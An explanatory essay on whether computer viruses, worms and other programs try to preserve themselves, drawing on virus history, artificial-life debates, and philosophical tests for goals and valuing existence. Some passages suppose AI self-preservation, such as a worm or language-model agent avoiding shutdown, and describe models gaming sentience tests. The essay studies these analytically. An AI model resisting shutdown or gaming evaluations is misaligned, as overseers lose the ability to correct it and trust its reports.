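# Do computer viruses and self-replicating programs try to preserve themselves?

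## Computer viruses, worms and the question of whether they try to survive

A computer virus is a program that spreads by inserting copies of itself into other programs. A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Many of these programs do things that would look like an effort to stay alive if an animal did them. Some viruses intercept requests to read the disk and, when a read would expose the infection, return what the clean disk would contain. A virus in memory can also intercept the keystrokes that would restart the computer and clear the virus from memory. Others attack anti-virus software, or change their own code from one copy to the next so that a scanner that looks for known patterns finds no match.

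People often describe computer viruses and worms in the language of survival. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, wrote of the simplest worm they had built that its "sole purpose in life is to stay alive". *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) denies that viruses are alive but still lists camouflage as "self-protective behavior". Such behaviour could have several explanations. A virus may disable a scanner because a programmer wrote instructions to do so, or because copies that did so outlasted copies that did not. Or the program might have some interest of its own in continuing to exist. An observer who sees only that the scanner stops and the virus remains can't tell which explanation is right.

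### Definitions and early history

The usual definition of a virus comes from Fred Cohen, who was then a graduate student at the University of Southern California. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) dated the idea to 3 November 1983 and linked it to a weekly seminar on computer security. His teacher Leonard Adleman suggested the name, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that alters other programs so that they contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". Each infected program may then act as a virus too.

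Cohen also offered a much wider formal definition. Spafford objected that it includes anything capable of self-reproduction, so compilers, text editors and ordinary file-transfer programs would count as viruses. A better term for the wider class is "self-replicating program", meaning any program that produces copies of itself when run, whether or not it is harmful. Viruses and worms both belong to this class, but a virus needs a host program, whose code it changes, while a worm leaves other programs unchanged.

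The idea of a machine that copies itself is older than any of these programs. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined machines surrounded by spare parts, each with a description of itself and computer-controlled arms for collecting and assembling the parts. That world was too complicated to analyse, so he turned to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have one of several states and change at each step by a fixed rule that depends only on their neighbours. Farmer and Belin (1990) explain in *Artificial Life* that he found a pattern on this grid that contains a description of itself. Under the rule, the information in the description flows out through a "constructing arm" and produces a second copy. The pattern reproduces because the rule, applied to that arrangement of cells, produces another like it, and no desire for offspring is involved.

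Programs that moved between real computers appeared in the early 1970s on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. Shoch and Hupp credit B. Thomas, of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, with Creeper. It would start to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, move there with its files and current state, and start running again. It occupied one machine at a time. R. Tomlinson wrote a version that also replicated itself at times. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out.

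Shoch and Hupp built their own worms at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 computers shared a network and many stood idle at night. Each worm had several segments, one to a machine, and each segment stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. The segments exchanged status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as failed, and one of them was assigned to find an idle machine and copy the program to it. The idle machine had to accept the request, since the network offered no way to seize a computer running something else. These worms did useful work. One tested network connections across as many as 120 machines, and another telephoned people to wake them up.

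A small worm malfunctioned one night, and in the morning Shoch and Hupp found dozens of machines down. Any machine they restarted soon loaded the worm's program and crashed again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted as it crossed the network. Each new segment then failed as soon as it started, so the worm remained short of segments and kept searching. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, but Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency exit, a special packet that would stop every running worm. When they sent it, all worm activity ceased, though about 100 machines around the building were still down.

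Viruses spread on personal computers. Elk Cloner appeared on the Apple II in 1981, followed in January 1986 by Brain, which Spafford gives as the first significant MS-DOS virus. Seven years later, several thousand viruses were known. Virus writers had begun to add protective features, and an early one was the self-marker, a tag by which a virus detects that a copy of it is already present. Without a marker, a virus would infect the same file repeatedly, and the file's growth would reveal the infection. Spafford calls this self-recognition, but the virus only checks for a string of bytes or some similar sign and cannot tell a copy of itself from the tag alone. Defenders could therefore plant the tag in a clean system, and the virus would not infect it.

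### The debate over whether viruses are alive

By 1990 some scientists had begun to ask whether such programs were alive. They worked in artificial life, a young field that studies life in general by building systems that behave like living things. At the field's second conference, in February 1990, several of them insisted that "virus" was more than a metaphor, according to a newspaper report, *Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* (1990).

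The physicist Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin thought no single property separates living things from everything else. Mules, for example, are alive but cannot reproduce. So they listed eight properties of life and checked computer viruses against them. Viruses had most of the eight, but it was doubtful whether they had stability or the ability to evolve. Farmer and Belin concluded that computer viruses were not fully alive, and that life is better thought of as a matter of degree.

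One important omission from Farmer and Belin's list is purposeful behaviour, which the biologist Jacques Monod had made one of his three marks of life. They explain in a footnote that purpose seemed to them as difficult to define as life itself. That is a fair reason for leaving it out, but it means that a high score on the list doesn't show whether viruses have purposes. Farmer and Belin still use purposeful language when they write that a virus senses changes in the computer and responds to them "in order to procreate".

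Stephen Hawking brought the claim to a wider public in August 1994, when he said at a computer trade show in Boston, "I think computer viruses should count as life" (Watts, 1994, *Hawking says computer virus is form of life*). He gave the argument at more length in a lecture, *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996), where he defined life as an ordered system that sustains itself against the tendency toward disorder and produces others like it. He said a living thing usually has a set of instructions and a mechanism to carry them out, which in biology are genes and metabolism. A computer virus has only the instructions and reprograms the metabolism of its host. Hawking called it "a rather degenerate form" of life for that reason, but still counted it as life because most living things, including humans, depend on other living things to survive.

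Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, told Watts he agreed that computer viruses are about as alive as biological ones, but said "that's not very alive". He thinks a living thing should have some independence, which neither kind of virus has. His Ars Electronica essay, *Mind Viruses*, explains that cells and computers suit parasites because they copy information accurately and obey instructions in the information they have copied. Hawking's reply about parasites does not fully answer Dawkins's point about independence. A tapeworm lives off its host's food but digests and grows with its own cells, while a computer virus, on Hawking's own description, lacks any part that could sustain it.

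Spafford examined the question in the most detail and answered no. He used Farmer and Belin's list of properties and added growth, which they had considered but left out, as a ninth.

| Property | Farmer and Belin | Spafford |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in space-time | Yes: a pattern on a storage device | A near match, though it is doubtful that the pattern exists in space |
| Self-reproduction | Yes: it copies itself to other computers | Apparently, but the computer does the copying |
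| A stored self-representation | Yes | Yes, the most obvious match: the code serves as its own template, much as DNA does |
| Metabolism | It uses the host's, as a biological virus does | No: the computer spends the energy |
| Functional interaction with the environment | Yes | Yes: it examines and alters the host system |
| Interdependence of parts | Yes: erasing instructions can kill it | Yes, but a virus taken apart works again once reassembled, as an organism would not |
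| Stability under disturbance | In part: it withstands small noise, and many fail under large electrical disturbances | Yes: some run on almost any configuration of a popular computer |
| Ability to evolve | Mainly through human programmers | No |
| Growth | Left out, since crystals and garbage dumps grow too | Yes: the number of infected systems roughly doubled each year |

Spafford attributes a virus's apparent reproduction and metabolism to the computer that runs it. If someone builds a Xerox machine from its blueprints, the machine can copy those blueprints, but nobody would say that the blueprints reproduce themselves. The agent is whatever interprets them, which for a virus is the computer. Similarly, a virus seems to consume electricity, but the computer would use the same amount running a game or, on most systems of the time, running nothing.

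A few years later, the computer scientist David Ackley answered the point about energy without naming Spafford. *Real artificial life* (Ackley, 2000) argues that a running program is a physical thing that takes up space in memory and gives off heat. The processor would produce the same heat running another program, but Ackley considers this irrelevant because, while this program runs, it directs where the energy goes. He and Spafford disagree about whether to attribute the energy use to the program or to the computer, not about any measurement. The answer depends on whether one counts the code alone as the organism or the code together with the computer.

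Ackley was willing to regard the whole expanding world of networked computers as artificial life. He pointed out that computer viruses are not models of anything, so they escape the objection, often made to artificial life, that a model of a hurricane won't get you wet. The Melissa virus was reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999, and it clogged mail and network servers that people relied on. To the objection that viruses are mere parasites, he replied that the insides of cells and computers are both very hospitable to parasites, which makes the computer look rather like a cell. His position is stronger than Hawking's because it includes the machinery that the virus lacks, but it also makes the claim to life less about the virus itself.

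Spafford's most useful point about self-preservation is that the striking behaviour of some viruses comes from their programmers. DenZuk seeks out and overwrites the Brain virus, and other viruses mark their territory or conceal themselves. Spafford says a programmer made every change to these viruses, usually to make them harder to find. Some code varies from copy to copy, but a person designed that variation, and it doesn't change what the code does. Spafford considers the objection that ordinary organisms also change through outside causes, such as background radiation, and answers that for viruses the programmer is the only source of change.

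Spafford's observation was about the viruses of 1994, and it would not hold for replicators that evolve without a plan. Nor does having a human author rule out that a program cares about anything, since a designer might conceivably build one that does. But if an author who wanted the virus to last would have written exactly this behaviour, then the behaviour gives no reason to think that the program itself wants to last.

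### Being alive and valuing one's life

Both sides in this debate were asking how to classify viruses, and neither answer settles whether a virus values its existence. Something can have all nine properties without anything mattering to it, so even if a virus had them all, we would have no reason to think that deleting it is bad for it. Similarly, most people call moss alive without supposing that it minds being removed.

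Conversely, a machine might value its existence without copying itself. The biologist Tom Ray had a private list of two requirements for life, self-replication and open-ended evolution. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, he describes imagining a conscious machine that met neither requirement but could take part as an equal in a debate about what life is. He found that he could not deny that the process inside it was alive, so he stopped testing candidates against a list. One could instead keep the list and say that the machine is conscious but not alive. Either way, it would be a better candidate for valuing its existence than a self-replicating virus.

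### Four meanings of self-preservation

"Self-preservation" can refer to four different claims about a program. The first is that its behaviour helps the program or its copies last longer. Any behaviour with this effect is survival-like behaviour, whatever explains it. The second is that preservation is the behaviour's function, either because a designer intended that effect or because the feature was selected for it. The third is that preservation is a goal, an outcome that the system represents and uses to choose between actions. The fourth is that the system values existing, so that its continued existence matters to it apart from any further use.

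Shoch and Hupp named one worm the Existential Worm and described it as living only to stay alive. It is a good test case for whether programs try to survive, because it did almost nothing except keep itself running. It found free machines, copied itself into them and then sat idle, though a copy could show a message on the screen. When a user restarted a machine to get it back, the remaining copies found another.

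The worm's behaviour clearly helped keep it running. Worms with the same machinery ran for weeks, and one ran for over a month. But such an effect can arise easily. The corrupt worm that crashed the building's computers was hard to stop partly because some of the doors were locked, which had nothing to do with any design or aim of the worm's.

Keeping the worm at full strength was also the recovery procedure's function, since Shoch and Hupp wrote it for that purpose. They wanted this because they were using the Existential Worm to test the control mechanism. Users reclaimed their machines too seldom to test it properly, so the two added a self-destruct timer that made each segment expire after a random interval and hand its machine back. The features for ending and replacing segments both served the test, though someone who saw only the replacements would have called it a program built to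 survive.

The timer also makes it less obvious what "self" means in self-preservation. Segments expired while the worm continued. If a network fault separated the segments of a two-segment worm, each would treat the other as dead and recruit a new partner. There would then be two worms, and nothing in the program would identify either as the original.

Whether the worm had a goal is harder to decide. Each segment stored a list of the other segments and the number of machines the worm should occupy, and a shortfall set off a search. On a generous reading, the system represented an outcome and acted on it. But the stored number was only a count of machines, and the program did not compare actions by whether they would keep it running. Too long a silence simply triggered a routine. Reading the code can settle such questions for a program this small. Larger systems call for tests that change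 what the behaviour would achieve and check whether the behaviour changes too.

A modified version of the worm that made wake-up calls could be a clearer case. Every segment of the original held the list of calls, so that the calls would still go out if one machine failed. Suppose a later version could predict the results of its actions, represented being switched off as a state in which nobody gets called, and avoided being switched off for that reason. Staying in operation would then be one of its goals. This would be instrumental self-preservation, which means staying in operation because another goal requires it. The worm would no longer have that reason after making the last call.

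A worm that valued its existence would still have something to lose when the list was empty and nobody wanted anything more from it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for anything to matter to a system. Many require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and some look instead to the work a living body does to keep itself alive. The Existential Worm gives no sign of either. It had no task beyond keeping itself running because Shoch and Hupp were still testing the machinery and had not yet given it one, though this can make it look like the purest case of a program that exists for its own sake. They had also written the instruction that made it stop when the stop packet arrived.

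## Tests for telling a valued existence from a programmed response

Shoch and Hupp wrote the Existential Worm, so they knew exactly why it replaced a lost segment. Often nobody knows this about a program, because its author is unknown or because it came out of a training process. Watching such a program survive does not show whether survival is one of its goals, or whether it values existing. No field has a single test for that, so this section assembles five from separate literatures, including causal models of agents, research on how animals respond to death, and the study of animal sentience. The tests concern where a behaviour comes from, how flexible it is, whether the system has a model of itself, how it represents its own end, and whether it weighs survival against other goods.

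A harmless program shows how the tests work. Many Linux computers use a service manager called systemd to start background programs and keep track of them. An administrator can set it to restart a web server whenever the server crashes, and to give up after a certain number of crashes in quick succession. Stopping the server with the administrator's stop command does not trigger a restart. Someone who didn't know about systemd and kept ending the server by force would see it come back each time, and might well say that it refused to die.

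### Origin

Survival-like behaviour may come from the system's own aim, its author's aim, or selection among copies that differed. The service manager's restart rule clearly comes from its author's aim. Programmers wrote it because servers crash when nobody is there to fix them, and an administrator applied it to this server. Selection would have required a population of earlier versions in which those with the rule outlasted those without it.

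As with Spafford's viruses, the programmers' reasons fully explain the restarts, so the restarts aren't evidence of whether the server wishes for anything. The explanation doesn't rule out a wish either, since selection produced animals' dread of capture and the animals still feel it.

Teleofunctionalists hold that whether something has a mind depends partly on how it came about. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) attribute this view to Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander, and contrast it with their own. In a famous thought experiment, chance produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Teleofunctionalists say that Swampman has no mind because it has the wrong history. Schwitzgebel and Pober take no side on whether history affects the mind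 itself. They claim that an entity's history affects what we are justified in believing about its mind, and the origin test needs only this weaker claim.

### Flexibility

A system might protect itself because of what the protection achieves, or it might do something that happens to protect it. To separate the two, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Watching the rock block the pipe would not reveal this, so the test has to cover what would happen under other conditions.

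Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

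If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had the opportunity to learn about the change goes left. The mouse should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, because heading left is then the more likely way to end up on the right. A mouse that only has a habit of turning right would fail both tests.

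Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They pair each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, with another for the mechanism behind it, such as how slippery the ice is. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes. To find out what a decision is for, the experimenter blocks all of a variable's effects and checks whether the decision rule still responds to changes in that variable. If it no longer does, the variable mattered only as a means to something else.

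The imagined worm avoids being switched off so that its wake-up calls go out. The experimenter arranges for another computer to make the calls whatever happens to the worm. If the worm then stops avoiding shutdown, its self-preservation was instrumental. If it still avoids shutdown, staying in operation looks like a goal in its own right. This conclusion depends on which variables the model includes, though. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a model leaves out the real objective, their procedure labels whatever leads to it as the objective. An experimenter who didn't know about the calls would conclude that the worm valued staying on for its own sake. No experiment can rule out every hidden goal, so "for its own sake" always means "for no further purpose included in the model".

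The service manager does badly on this test. If a damaged data file makes the server crash and each restart damages the file further, the manager keeps restarting the server until it reaches its restart limit, which is just another rule that somebody wrote beforehand. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat with the same weakness. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt, though designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. On the causal definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent only together with the process that created it. The same goes for the manager and its programmers. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

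They extend the point to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The learned policy usually stays fixed once training stops, so the agent is the training process together with its policy, and generally not the policy alone. But a system that takes in information as it runs may adapt without retraining if its input can show that an action no longer has its old effect. Only an experiment can establish whether it does.

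The results can mislead in both directions. A system may fail to adapt merely because it cannot detect the change, or appear to adapt because its author foresaw it. A virus that lies low when it finds a scanner and spreads when it doesn't is switching between two responses its author prepared. The experiment is more informative when it changes something the author had not thought of.

Even a clear pass does not show whether a system feels anything. Kenton and colleagues give, as one example of an agent, a firm that would set a different price if its customers were more or less sensitive to price. The firm adapts to the consequences of its actions, but few people would conclude that it suffers when sales fall.

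### Self-model

A program could pursue the goal of keeping some process running without representing that process as itself. A virus's self-marker isn't such a representation, because it only lets the virus detect a tag. To have a self-model, a system would have to represent itself as one thing with a condition and a future, and use that representation in choosing what to do.

The service manager comes fairly close to this. For each program it manages, it keeps an entry that shows, among other things, whether the program is running or has failed, and it acts on that entry. The entry is richer than a tag because it changes as the program's condition changes. But it describes the web server, not the manager, so the manager is preserving another program rather than itself. If we treated both programs as a single system, that system would hold a record of part of its own condition. It would still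 have no representation of its future, because nothing in it predicts what will happen to the server or compares that prediction with an alternative.

Testing for a program's model of itself is harder when the program copies itself, because the self could be the running process, the stored file, or all the copies together. If the self is the running process, a program that sacrificed that process to save ten stored copies would be protecting the line of copies at its own expense. Before running the test, an experimenter has to say which of these counts as the self, and should look for a representation of that one.

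Theorists disagree about how much a self-model matters. Kenton and colleagues do not require one for agency, but they note that researcher Richard Ngo lists self-awareness among the marks of a goal-directed system. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that if an otherwise sophisticated alien species showed no sign of complex self-representation, this might be a reason to doubt that it was conscious. They add that self-representation is crucial to consciousness under higher-order theories. Under other theories, an animal can feel pain without representing itself as a thing with a future.

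### The end as permanent loss

People who fear death usually fear a permanent end. Research on animals suggests a way to test whether a program represents anything like this. *Death is common, so is understanding it* (Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró, 2020) defends a minimal concept of death that Monsó had proposed earlier. An animal has the concept if it can classify some dead individuals as dead with some reliability. Classifying an individual as dead means treating it as a being that one would expect to have the functions typical of living things, but that lacks them and cannot recover them.

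An animal can acquire a concept of death through experience. It learns to expect certain behaviour from the animals it lives among, and a corpse violates that expectation. After enough encounters with corpses, it learns that the dead don't come back to life. None of this takes language or abstract thought, and Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró conclude that the concept is probably fairly common in nature.

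*Mortality Awareness* gives Monsó's six signs of a cognitive reaction to death: it is learned, flexible, under the animal's control, independent of particular cues, variable within and between individuals, and not necessarily adaptive. Social insects, by contrast, have fixed reactions and remove dead nestmates in response to certain chemicals on the corpse. Most of the six signs can also be checked in a program. A program that always responds to a termination signal in one built-in way resembles the insects, however effective that response is.

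The minimal concept of death is about the deaths of others. Monsó's earlier paper, *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, lists seven components of the full scientific concept: loss of function, irreversibility, universality, personal mortality, inevitability, causality and unpredictability. Only loss of function and irreversibility belong to the minimal version. An animal could therefore understand what has happened to a dead companion and have no idea that the same will happen to it. A test of self-preservation has to include personal mortality, at least to the extent that the system applies the concept to itself. This requirement goes beyond Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró's account and against their aim of stopping scientists from demanding too much.

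A review of Monsó's work for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science notes that some readers might regard two of the conditions as part of a conception of death, meaning the beliefs and associations that surround the concept, rather than part of the concept itself. The test works on either reading, because a system that expects no recovery after a certain event and acts on that expectation represents the event as permanent.

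In the web server example, the service manager meets the first two conditions in a minimal sense. It has a setting that specifies that the server should be running, and it records that the server has stopped. It doesn't meet the third, because it treats a crash as reversible and attempts to restart the server. When it reaches its restart limit, it marks the server as failed, but an administrator can clear the mark and start the server again, so "failed" means only that the manager has stopped restarting it. The manager represents even less about its own end. When the computer shuts down, it stops the other services and then stops too.

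Permanence is hard to define for software, because a paused process can resume exactly where it was and an erased program can return from a backup. The closest thing to death is probably the loss of the last copy, or of whatever information made this running instance different from the others. An experiment could present the system with a pause and guaranteed restart in one condition and permanent erasure in another, keeping everything else the same. If the system resisted both equally, it would probably be reacting to interruption in general, and there would be no reason to think it had a representation of its own end.

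Passing this test should not be a requirement for valuing one's life. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró describe a view that natural selection has worked against animals understanding that death is inevitable, because the fear would make them less fit. They think animals without language are unlikely to understand that they must die. A mouse may still have a great deal at stake in escaping from a cat.

### Trade-offs and feeling

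An animal with a reflex withdraws whenever a stimulus is strong enough. If the animal is weighing the stimulus against something it wants, the strength needed to make it withdraw should depend on how much it wants that thing. Researchers who study animal sentience call experiments that check for this tests of motivational trade-offs. In a well-known one, according to Scientific American, a team gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying voltage and noted how strong a shock had to be before a crab abandoned its shell. A crab that tolerated stronger shocks to keep a good shell than to keep a poor one would be weighing the shock against the value of the shell.

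A test for self-preservation has to include survival among the things a program can trade off. An experimenter could make the program choose between staying in operation and completing a task, or require it to give up increasing amounts of something else it pursues for each further hour of operation. If the program gave up a little to continue but not a lot, and the amount varied sensibly with the circumstances, survival would have some weight in its choices. If it did so even when continuing brought it nothing else, that weight would not be merely instrumental.

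Restarting a service uses processor time and memory, but the service manager doesn't weigh this against anything else. An administrator could easily change this with a small script that prevented restarts when a laptop's battery was low, or one that calculated a score from the battery level and the importance of the server. With the score, restarts would vary smoothly with two competing considerations. Nobody would think that the script had given the manager feelings. A trade-off therefore shows that a system compares things on a common scale, but not whether the system feels anything when it does so.

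The same pattern is stronger evidence of sentience in a crab, where other evidence supports it. According to an essay by the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, quoted by the university news site YFile (2023), scientists have never had a single decisive test for sentience in animals. They have many markers, which are observable properties of behaviour and physiology, and the case for sentience rests on several of them together. A crab has an evolutionary history and a nervous system in common with other animals that show such markers. The manager has neither, so its trade-off is the only evidence.

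Birch told Scientific American that there is no comprehensive test for sentience in AI. He sees an obvious difficulty in adapting the animal experiments: "there is no behavior, as such, because there is no animal". Asking a model about its inner states isn't a good substitute, since it may just reproduce the human behaviour in its training data.

Even convincing evidence that a program has feelings would not show that it values its existence. A crab that leaves its shell to escape a shock shows that it dislikes the shock, but it may have no attitude to its own existence. A sentient program might similarly dislike certain states and be indifferent to deletion, particularly if deletion came without warning. Some philosophers would say that deletion was still bad for the program because it would lose the good experiences it might have had. But that is a claim about the program's interests, and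 an experiment on its choices would not confirm or refute it.

### Dennett and Searle on real and apparent aims

Even if a program did well on all the behavioural tests, philosophers would still disagree about whether it really had aims. The best-known disagreement on this is between Daniel Dennett and John Searle.

Kenton and colleagues draw on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) for their idea of an agent. The book distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it would be sensible for it to have. Dennett calls the last one the intentional stance. Someone playing a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, since working through its circuits would take far too long. Dennett holds that if this approach predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has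 beliefs and desires in the only sense there is. He allows that a thermostat has them in a minimal way, and sees no sharp line between thermostats and people.

The stance is of little use with the service manager. If we assume it wants the server to stay up, we can predict the first few restarts, but not that it will carry on when restarts do harm, or that it will give up after a fixed number. We can predict all of this from its settings. The same is true of most viruses. We can summarize a stealth virus's behavior by saying it wants to avoid detection, but someone who has read the code can predict both what it will do and when its disguise will fail. On Dennett's view, we would have more reason to attribute such a desire to a virus if it met one unforeseen threat after another with measures that made sense only as ways of surviving.

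Searle thinks this confuses real mental states, which he calls intrinsic, with "as-if" descriptions. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasts a person who is thirsty with a lawn that people call thirsty because it needs water. The person really is thirsty, but calling the lawn thirsty is a manner of speaking that ascribes no mental state to the grass. Searle argues that if as-if cases were real, everything would have a mind, because anything can be described this way. Water running downhill, for example, can be said to be trying to reach the bottom. He puts words and symbols in a third category, because their meaning derives from the people who use them.

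For Searle, then, a virus only behaves as if it wished to survive. The tag that stands for "already infected" does have a meaning, but that meaning comes from the programmer. He thinks better code would not change this, because running a program is never enough to produce a mind. In his 1980 "Chinese room" argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a huge rulebook. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but the person inside doesn't understand them. Ackley's point that viruses are not models of anything doesn't weaken Searle's argument against their having desires, because that argument doesn't depend on viruses simulating anything.

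Dennett answers Searle with a thought experiment in which a person who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to carry and protect his hibernation capsule. The robot must find energy and avoid dangers that its builder cannot foresee, so he gives it the ability to form its own plans. Dennett says that, on Searle's principles, the robot's aims are only its builder's aims, pursued indirectly. But biologists describe bodies as machines that genes have built for their own preservation, and by the same reasoning our aims would belong to our genes. Since we don't accept that about ourselves, Dennett sees no reason to say it of the robot.

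The story is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a program's aims merely because someone else supplied them. It is a weaker reply to Searle's main point, that brains have causal powers which programs lack, although Searle never produced a test for those powers. One objection to Dennett is that the intentional stance seems most useful to those who know least about the system. He replies that the patterns it picks out are objectively there, and that even an observer who could predict everything from physics would miss something by ignoring them. Neither philosopher's view gives any reason to think that the viruses of the last forty years mind deletion, so the dispute hardly matters for them. It would matter a great deal for a program that adapted to threats its makers had never considered.

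### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober give another reason for caution that doesn't depend on whether Searle or Dennett is right. They start with mimicry in biology. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because predators react to the resemblance. Schwitzgebel and Pober call the monarch the model, the viceroy the mimic and the predator the receiver. The monarch's pattern is S1, its toxicity is the further feature F, and the viceroy's pattern is S2. S2 counts as mimicry because the viceroy has it as a result of how receivers respond to something that looks like S1, given that S1 normally indicates F. Any toxicity of the viceroy's own isn't part of that explanation.

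They apply the same scheme to a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. Among people, the word normally indicates an intention to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers expected children to hear it that way, and the toy intends nothing. Schwitzgebel and Pober call it a consciousness mimic, which is anything whose apparent signs of consciousness are best explained in this way. The argument itself has two premises and a conclusion:

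1. In cases of mimicry, S2 is not normally sufficient grounds for inferring that the mimic has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics.
3. So in these systems we cannot infer consciousness from features that would normally indicate it in humans.

The main support for the second premise is the way language models learn. Pretraining, the first stage of training, strengthens whatever makes a model's output more like human text and weakens whatever makes it less so. The model's answers would therefore have been different if the texts had been different, even in the same world, and a change in the world would have affected the answers only by changing the texts. Kenton and colleagues run experiments to test similar claims about what an output depends on. When people write that they don't want to die, it is usually because they don't. A model that learned from their writing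 may produce the same words, but it would probably write cheerfully about being switched off if people had always written cheerfully about death.

This conclusion leaves open whether the systems are conscious. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) sets out an earlier version in five steps that goes a little further. It adds that any other argument for a mimic's consciousness would be highly contentious for the foreseeable future, and concludes that we are not justified in attributing consciousness to the mimic. Schwitzgebel notes that one could avoid this conclusion by denying that a particular system is a mimic, or by giving an independent argument that the mimic is conscious.

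In the comments on that post, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias objected that AI systems develop through something like evolution, and that their designers don't fully understand the process. He suggested that the systems might start by imitating a capacity and end up really having it, perhaps through different inner workings from ours. At some point the only way to mimic a property may be to reproduce it. A butterfly that evolved to copy the monarch's poison as well as its pattern would be poisonous, even if its chemistry was different.

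Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) accept that a mimic can end up with F, the real feature. They imagine a butterfly for which the easiest way to get the right wing colours is to make a toxic chemical, and they grant that a language model might similarly acquire some humanlike inner states by imitating us. How likely this is depends on how demanding the receiver is. A receiver that could detect any difference might accept only the real thing, but people enjoy quite crude imitations, and the "hello" toy is enough for a child. In any case, they say, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who thinks the mimic has F, who must either argue for F directly or show that nothing could produce S2 without it.

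The mimicry argument is a fair reply to anyone who infers a mind from fluent conversation, but it loses some of its force as training moves away from imitation. Developers also reward models for correct answers and for achieving goals. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that such models are no longer pure mimics, though they think the core of the models' behaviour still comes from pretraining. If a language-model agent takes steps to keep itself running because such steps have helped it complete tasks, neither fear nor imitation of human fear is the best explanation. The flexibility test is better suited to this kind of behaviour, while the mimicry argument is still a good reply to what the model says about itself.

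Computer viruses also use mimicry, but they mimic uninfected disks and ordinary files rather than conscious beings. When a stealth virus passes off an infected disk as clean, the model is an uninfected disk, the receiver is a scanner or a user, and F is the absence of infection. A virus that looks like an ordinary document works in the same way. The scheme fits these cases well, and it gives users a reason not to infer that a file is harmless because it looks harmless. It doesn't help settle whether the virus has a mind, since an ordinary file has no mind and the disguise doesn't suggest one. People are tempted to credit a virus with a will to live because it hides, not because its disguise resembles a frightened animal. The origin test addresses that temptation by attributing the hiding to the programmer. A virus would be a consciousness mimic only if it displayed a message begging the user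 not to delete it, and even then it would be a very simple one, like the toy.

### The gaming problem

Birch has described a related difficulty with the tests themselves, called the gaming problem. If a language model showed every known marker of sentience, it might do so because it was sentient or because it had learned how to persuade us. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* raises this problem in discussing Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became famous in June 2022 for claiming that a language model had feelings.

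In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch explains why the problem of faked signs of sentience hardly arises with animals. When a mouse behaves as if it were sentient, sentience is the best explanation, because nobody has to wonder whether the mouse knows what humans find persuasive and is using that knowledge. A language model's training data may well contain everything it would need to do this, including the scientific literature on which behaviours count as markers of sentience.

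A model can game a test without intending to deceive. If it has learned from thousands of stories in which characters bargain for their lives, it may produce well-judged trade-offs between survival and other goods only because such stories contain them. It could give a flawless account of its own death for the same reason. This problem affects the tests for trade-offs, self-models and the representation of an end when the evidence is text. A simple virus cannot game a test for sentience, though its author may well have designed it to evade antivirus scanners.

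Birch proposes looking beneath behaviour for computational markers, features of how a system processes information that a well-supported theory would link to consciousness. He told IEEE Spectrum that he would not claim to have the solution, but that he had been part of a 19-person working group that studied the matter in 2022 and 2023. The approach avoids the problem of persuasive text, but it relies on theories of consciousness that remain in dispute. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that methods based on the common ground between rival theories are helpful, but that fewer theorists will accept the indicators as they become more substantial.

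### How much each test can settle

The tests carry different weight depending on whether one wants to know that survival is a system's goal or that the system values existing.

| Test | For having survival as a goal | For valuing existence | Where theorists disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evidence | Evidence | Whether history helps to make something a mind or only affects what we may believe about it |
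| Flexibility | Necessary | Evidence | Whether adaptive behaviour is enough for a real aim (Dennett) or only for an as-if one (Searle) |
| Self-model | Necessary if the goal is to preserve itself as such | Disputed | Whether consciousness requires self-representation |
| Ending | Necessary if the goal is to avoid a permanent end | Evidence | How much of the human concept of death to require |
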